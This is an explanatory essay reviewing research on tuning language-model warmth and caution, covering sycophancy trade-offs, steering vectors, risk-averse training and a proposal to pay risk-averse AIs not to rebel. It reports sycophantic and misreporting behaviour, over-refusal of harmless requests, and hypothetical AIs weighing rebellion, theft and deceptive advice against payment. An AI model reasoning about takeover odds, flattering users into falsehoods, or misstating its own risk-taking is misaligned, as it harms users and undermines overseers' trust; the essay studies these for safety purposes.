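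Most of the losses shrank or disappeared. After warm training, Llama's mathematics score fell by 1 point, and its scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA didn't change. Its empathy score in counselling rose from 3.47 to 3.61 out of 5. At least on these tests, a model can therefore become slightly more empathetic without answering factual questions less accurately.

Matching the tasks may not have been the reason. The new dataset was less than a third the size of the old one, so the models also had less training. Several of the examples came from the training portions of the tests, so the models may have gained skills that hid some of the damage. There was also no version with neutral answers to the same questions, the kind of control that Shi and colleagues had said the earlier study needed.

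Honesty did not recover as well. The MASK test finds out what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure:

| Model | Before training | Warm answers | Tone adapted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Warm training lowered the honesty score in all three models, even though the data matched the tasks. The test has only 125 questions, so differences of less than about 12 points could easily be due to chance, but Llama's 23-point drop is too large for that. Adapting the tone led to higher scores than constant warmth in every model, though two still scored lower than they had at the start.

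This complicates the claim in the paper's title. Both sets of answers responded to the same questions, so the mismatch with the tests should have been about the same. The sets differed in how GPT-4o replied. But the firm answers also taught the models to correct mistaken users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of warmth either. The honesty score is also erratic, since training on the original ChatGPT answers had doubled Qwen's score in the earlier experiment.

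The researchers also put emotional remarks before or after 1,664 questions. The effects differed from those in the warmth study. Honesty improved in every model tested. Medical reasoning usually got worse, most of all in the original Llama, which fell from 43% to 29% and sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering a medical question. Llama's warm version lost only about 4 points, so task-matched training seems to have made it less easily distracted by emotion, at least in medicine.

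### Warm style, understanding and concern

"Empathy" covers at least three things that a designer might want to change separately: speaking warmly, working out what someone feels, and wanting things to go well for them. A swindler can speak warmly and understand a victim's feelings without caring about the victim's welfare, while a surgeon who cares a great deal about a patient may sound cold.

The warmth study mainly changed the models' style. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, so it depends on the impression the model makes. They used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to calculate how much more likely a passage was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". People who read the answers also rated the trained models as warmer. The 2025 title called the models "warm and empathetic", but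 the 2026 title calls them only "warm".

Shi and colleagues found that this automatic score is a poor measure of empathy. In a test with responses written by hand, "OK" scored higher than a two-sentence reply that expressed sympathy and offered to listen. In pairs of answers, one empathetic and one short and neutral, the score matched human ratings of which was more empathetic only 12% of the time, compared with at least 85% for the other measures they tried.

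A friendly style doesn't guarantee concern for the user. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes a warm model that was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, a well-known hoax. The model replied that it was fascinating how coughing could sometimes provide relief. Someone concerned about the user would have told them to call an ambulance.

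Concern for welfare could make a model more careful with the facts, because false medical advice harms people. But concern that responds only to how someone feels now, like Byrnes's sympathy reward, could lead the model to tell comforting lies.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded more than style. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on three scores:

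1. How accurately the model described the user's situation and feelings.
2. How warmly and well it expressed itself.
3. How far the answer met a need the user had not stated.

They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any score is low. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is only 0.25. A model therefore can't earn a high reward for friendly language alone.

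The model's empathy score in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92, and its mathematics score stayed at 87%. Its TriviaQA and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. Drops that small could be chance in a single run, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding understanding reduces accuracy as much as training for a warm style does.

### Disagreeing kindly

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it overly agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this as a sign that the conflict between warmth and accuracy already affects products people use. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* adds that companies still face commercial pressure to build engaging chatbots. The episode shows that a personality change can go wrong on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that warmth was the cause, because an update to a commercial model can change many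 things at once and no public version differed only in tone.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer. One of its illustrations is a team leader who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and insists, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate. A sycophantic reply would agree, and a cold one would point out the lack of evidence but ignore the frustration. A good reply would acknowledge the frustration and still point out the lack of evidence.

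Many tests of sycophancy count any acknowledgement of feelings against a model. Pulipaka and colleagues instead scored two failures separately: giving in to the user, and ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their feelings or situation. With ordinary instructions, the eight models gave in to the user in 26–64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Seven of them showed the second failure in at most 5.5% of the conversations designed to test for it.

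An instruction to put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic and more prone to coldness, though the increase in coldness was statistically significant in only five. The researchers then wrote a balanced instruction for four of the models. It told them to hold their position under pressure but also to recognise what the user had shared. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the most:

| Instruction | Gave in to the user | Failed to respond properly to feelings |
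|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the instruction that put accuracy first and wouldn't notice that it made the model much colder. The balanced instruction reduced both problems, although it left more sycophancy than the accuracy-first one. GPT-6 Astra gave in 27.4% of the time with ordinary instructions, 8.2% with the balanced one and 3.1% when told to put accuracy first. Warmth and firmness are therefore partly separable, though nobody has yet fully achieved both.

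The balanced instruction may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted it by hand to do well on their own scoring rules. The benchmark also measures whether a model yields to pressure rather than whether it knows the facts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that yielding and knowledge were largely separate in Gemma-3, another Google model. Steering the model toward truthfulness made its answers more accurate, but the model changed correct answers just as often when users pushed back. Steering against sycophancy greatly reduced those changes and had little effect on accuracy.

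Warmth has been harder than accuracy to separate from sycophancy. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model away from sycophancy, it also became colder, even after they removed the overlap between the two vectors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses to a client. These examples could supply the combination of warmth and honest disagreement that was nearly absent from the data used to create those vectors.

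## Can an AI be made more cautious and otherwise stay the same?

Caution sounds like one trait, but the word covers at least four tendencies:

1. Aversion to uncertain payoffs, such as taking a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100.
2. Reluctance to act, such as leaving a file alone in case deleting it is a mistake.
3. Unwillingness to assert what one does not know.
4. Refusal of risky requests, such as a question about mixing dangerous chemicals.

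Avoiding the worst outcome can conflict with avoiding uncertain claims. If someone describes chest pain that might be a heart attack, an assistant meant to avoid the worst outcome tells them to call an ambulance, while one meant to avoid uncertain claims may say only that it can't diagnose the pain.

### Learning from the worst outcomes

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises its average reward. Designers can make it averse to uncertain payoffs by having it maximise the average of only its worst outcomes, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They choose what share of outcomes to include in that average. Including 100% gives an ordinary agent, and smaller shares make it more cautious.

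Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, which always earns 7 points, or a shortcut. The shortcut earns 10 points nine times in ten, but one time in ten the robot crashes and loses 10.

| Share of outcomes counted | Value of main road | Value of short cut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 8 | Short cut |
| 70% | 7 | 7.1 | Short cut |
| 60% | 7 | 6.7 | Main road |
| 20% | 7 | 0 | Main road |

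In the last row, half of the worst 20% of short-cut trips are crashes and half are successes, so they average zero. The choice changes when the share of trips averaged falls below two-thirds. A designer who lowered the share from 100% to 70% would see no change in the choice and might wrongly conclude that the setting did nothing.

The cautious robot gives up an average of 1 point per trip. It also misses the chance to improve through practice, because it avoids the short cut. If practice would cut the crash rate to 2%, the worst 20% of short-cut trips would average 8 points, and even the cautious robot would prefer the short cut.

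The same setting can make the robot reluctant to act, but only when doing nothing is safe. Suppose the main road is closed and staying put earns nothing. With the share at 15%, the short cut is worth −3.3, so the robot stays put. Now suppose the parcel contains urgent medicine, and failing to deliver it loses 50 points, in addition to the penalty for any crash. Staying put is then worth −50 and the short cut −36.7, so the robot takes the short cut.

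Researchers have also used CVaR to make language models less likely to produce rare but harmful answers. An earlier method fixed the level of caution during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes the level of caution as an input, so users can change that level without retraining.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Brains may also track more than the average reward. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how much reward they predict. They proposed that some neurons learn more from rewards that are better than predicted, and others more from rewards that are worse.

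Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles on a prediction of 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles on 7.5, and one that gives bad surprises three times the weight of good ones settles on 2.5. A reward of 6 should then make the neuron that predicts 7.5 fire less than usual and the other two fire more. Dabney and colleagues found this kind of variation in recordings from mice. The neurons that needed a larger reward before firing more than usual also tended to respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones.

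In 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues tested the idea in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. Neurons there represented both the average reward and how much it varied. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted the information about variability but left the average intact. One major class of cells mainly represented the high end of the possible rewards, and another mainly the low end.

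An agent built this way could become more cautious by giving more weight to its pessimistic predictions. But neither experiment tested whether changing that balance makes an animal cautious across many situations. Drugs are much less precise. Dopamine agonists, for example, are linked to a range of compulsions.

### Steering a model toward risk

Steering a language model can change what it says about risk without changing the risks it takes. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, derived steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two games from psychology, in which a player keeps turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for more reward, at a growing risk of loss. They also answered a questionnaire about risky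 activities and a Big Five questionnaire, which the researchers scored by how closely the answers matched a typical risk-taker's profile.

Some vectors came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a game. Others came from the model's own choices, by comparing its activity on card layouts where it tended to turn over many cards with layouts where it tended to turn over few. The rest came from descriptions of people, either risk-takers or people with a risk-taker's Big Five profile. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test had a clearly larger effect than random vectors did:

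| Source of the vector | Changed play | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on play came from cues to choose large numbers, such as "as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed these cues and other shortcuts from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on play remained.

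The vectors derived from the model's own choices changed its play the most, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game. They may represent which card layouts look favourable more than how much risk the model will accept. A vector that works in only one game has not changed a trait. In people, some genetic variants affect speeding, drinking and smoking together, which suggests a broader tendency to take risks.

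The vectors built from game instructions also moved the Big Five answers toward the risk-taker's profile, which combines high openness and extraversion with low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The vectors that changed play were nearly at right angles to those that changed answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined one of each and reversed one of them, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

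### Training a model to be risk-averse

Training has produced a broader change. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a description in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to respond the same way without the description. The training covered open-ended decisions in areas such as personal finance and charity, but no multiple-choice gambles with stated probabilities.

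The researchers tried to train models to a specific degree of caution, at which a model would value a coin flip for $100 at about $38. It would then take $39 for certain over the gamble, but prefer the gamble to a certain $37. The training made two Gemma models much more risk-averse and had a weaker effect on two Qwen models. Where it worked well, the preference persisted when the researchers replaced probabilities with words such as "likely", or had the model act through a software tool instead of choosing an answer.

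General ability hardly changed. Average scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. But all four models came to prefer short-term rewards more, while other tendencies, including power-seeking, changed less or in different directions. One possible reason for the shift toward short-term rewards is that someone who prefers a small, certain gain may also be expected to want it now. Because the comparison was with the original models, the training method could account for part of the shift.

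The degree of caution was also hard to control. The larger Gemma model tended to answer without calculating, and it was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right amount.

Training for other qualities can increase risk aversion by accident. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained an early model, Mistral 7B, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Before this training, most of its answers about its attitude to risk were neutral. Afterwards, 98% were risk-averse, and telling it to love risk did not easily reverse this. The researchers also had the model predict how much companies would invest, based on their conference calls with investors. Training on any one of the three qualities improved the forecasts, but training on all three made the model so cautious that it predicted almost no change for any company.

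Results from newer models suggest this side effect is avoidable. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which is as close to risk-neutral as the test could measure. Most other recent models were also nearly risk-neutral, although their developers train them to avoid harm.

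Claude Sonnet 5 was still more cautious when the stakes were higher. The discount it applied for risk grew from about 10% to 24% when the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. A test with small sums would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones.

Claude Opus 5 was the most risk-averse of the leading models, but some of its choices may reflect a different trait. In one scenario, it could accept a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on a rule that would allow either 80 or 10. It chose the 14, saying that oversight catches its mistakes and that it does not value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were offered 34 decisions as the alternative to the gamble. Both calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. If Opus 5's explanation is accurate, reducing its risk aversion might not change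 its choice, while reducing its respect for oversight would.

### Would a risk-averse AI cooperate?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, argues that risk aversion could protect people from an AI whose goals turn out badly. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. MacAskill and Thornley therefore propose training AIs to care less about each additional dollar, for example:

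utility = 1 − e^(−0.01 × wealth in dollars)

Utility can never exceed 1, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, which is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

More risk aversion is not always safer. Suppose the AI could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the formula above, the theft is worth 0.09 and the $394 deal is worth 0.50, so the AI cooperates. If the AI were ten times as risk-averse, with 0.1 in place of 0.01, the theft would be worth 0.63 and no deal could be worth more than 0.51, so the AI would steal the $10.

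The caution is meant to apply only to the AI's own resources. Forethought compares such an AI to hedge fund traders, who are usually careful with their own money but take more risks with the fund's because of how the fund pays them. But Forethought also warns that training might bring out a generally timid or unambitious character. Dhoot and colleagues found a shift toward short-term rewards, which is early evidence that the effects can spread.

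In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that a merely risk-averse AI would wait for a safer opportunity. He was discussing honesty, not payments, but the warning also applies to this plan. If the AI later thinks that a rebellion has a 99% chance of success and that people have a 98% chance of paying, no payment is large enough. Byrnes relies instead on pride in being honest, which suggests that what an agent fears losing may matter more than how strongly it dislikes risk.

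MacAskill and Thornley accept that extremely powerful AIs might rebel, but they hope earlier, weaker ones would take payment to reveal their true goals and help with safety research. In online comments, Thornley describes risk aversion as a failsafe for cases where training fails to produce good motives, so he agrees with Byrnes that it is no substitute for niceness. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious AIs would also deprive people of warning from early, failed rebellions. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its bad goals would give a similar warning without the damage.

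A harder problem is advice that people can't check. In an exchange with Thornley, Byrnes imagined asking a risk-averse AI how to prevent a more dangerous AI from taking over. If people pay only for plans that convince them, the AI does better by offering an appealing plan than an honest one they might reject. Thornley suggested paying $500 for almost any plan and adding a bonus later if humanity survives and approves of the work.

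This gives the AI only a weak reason to be honest, because the utility curve that lets a small payment satisfy it also makes additional money worth little to it. The $500 payment already provides 99.3% of the greatest possible utility, so the AI would not accept even a 0.7% chance of losing it to earn the bonus. Thornley agrees and suggests a smaller first payment. At $100, the bonus would matter much more, but the AI would rebel if it thought it had more than about a 63% chance of success.

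### One setting or four?

Refusals show most clearly that the four kinds of caution can occur separately. On the risk tests, Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse but refused none of its 17,750 prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They describe it as more extremely risk-averse, but it refused the question about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option came first. A dislike of risk should not depend on the order of the options. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons and may have been reacting to the wording.

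Making a model refuse more often also has drawbacks. For example, the trait adapter that made Llama more agreeable helped it resist jailbreaks but made it refuse more harmless requests.

A model's unwillingness to guess can also have its own setting. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for saying that it doesn't know. Even if it is neutral about risk, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Raising the penalty to 9 raises the threshold to 90%. This works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right, and a higher threshold makes it withhold more answers that would have been right.

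*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) uses a threshold to decide when a model should decline a programming task it probably can't solve. When the researchers chose the threshold on one set of problems and tried it on another, the error rate on accepted tasks stayed mostly below the chosen limit, although the mathematical guarantee no longer applied. The limit controls which tasks the model attempts, but it gives designers no direct way to change how the model gambles or which dangerous questions it refuses.

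One caution setting therefore can't serve all four purposes. CVaR can limit bad outcomes, a penalty for acting can discourage unnecessary actions, a penalty for errors can discourage guessing, and refusal training can cover dangerous requests. These settings may still affect one another. For example, training Mistral to be harmless, helpful and honest also made it risk-averse. But the assistant in the chest pain example needs a strong aversion to bad outcomes and a low threshold for speaking up, and turning up a single caution setting would strengthen that aversion while also raising the threshold.
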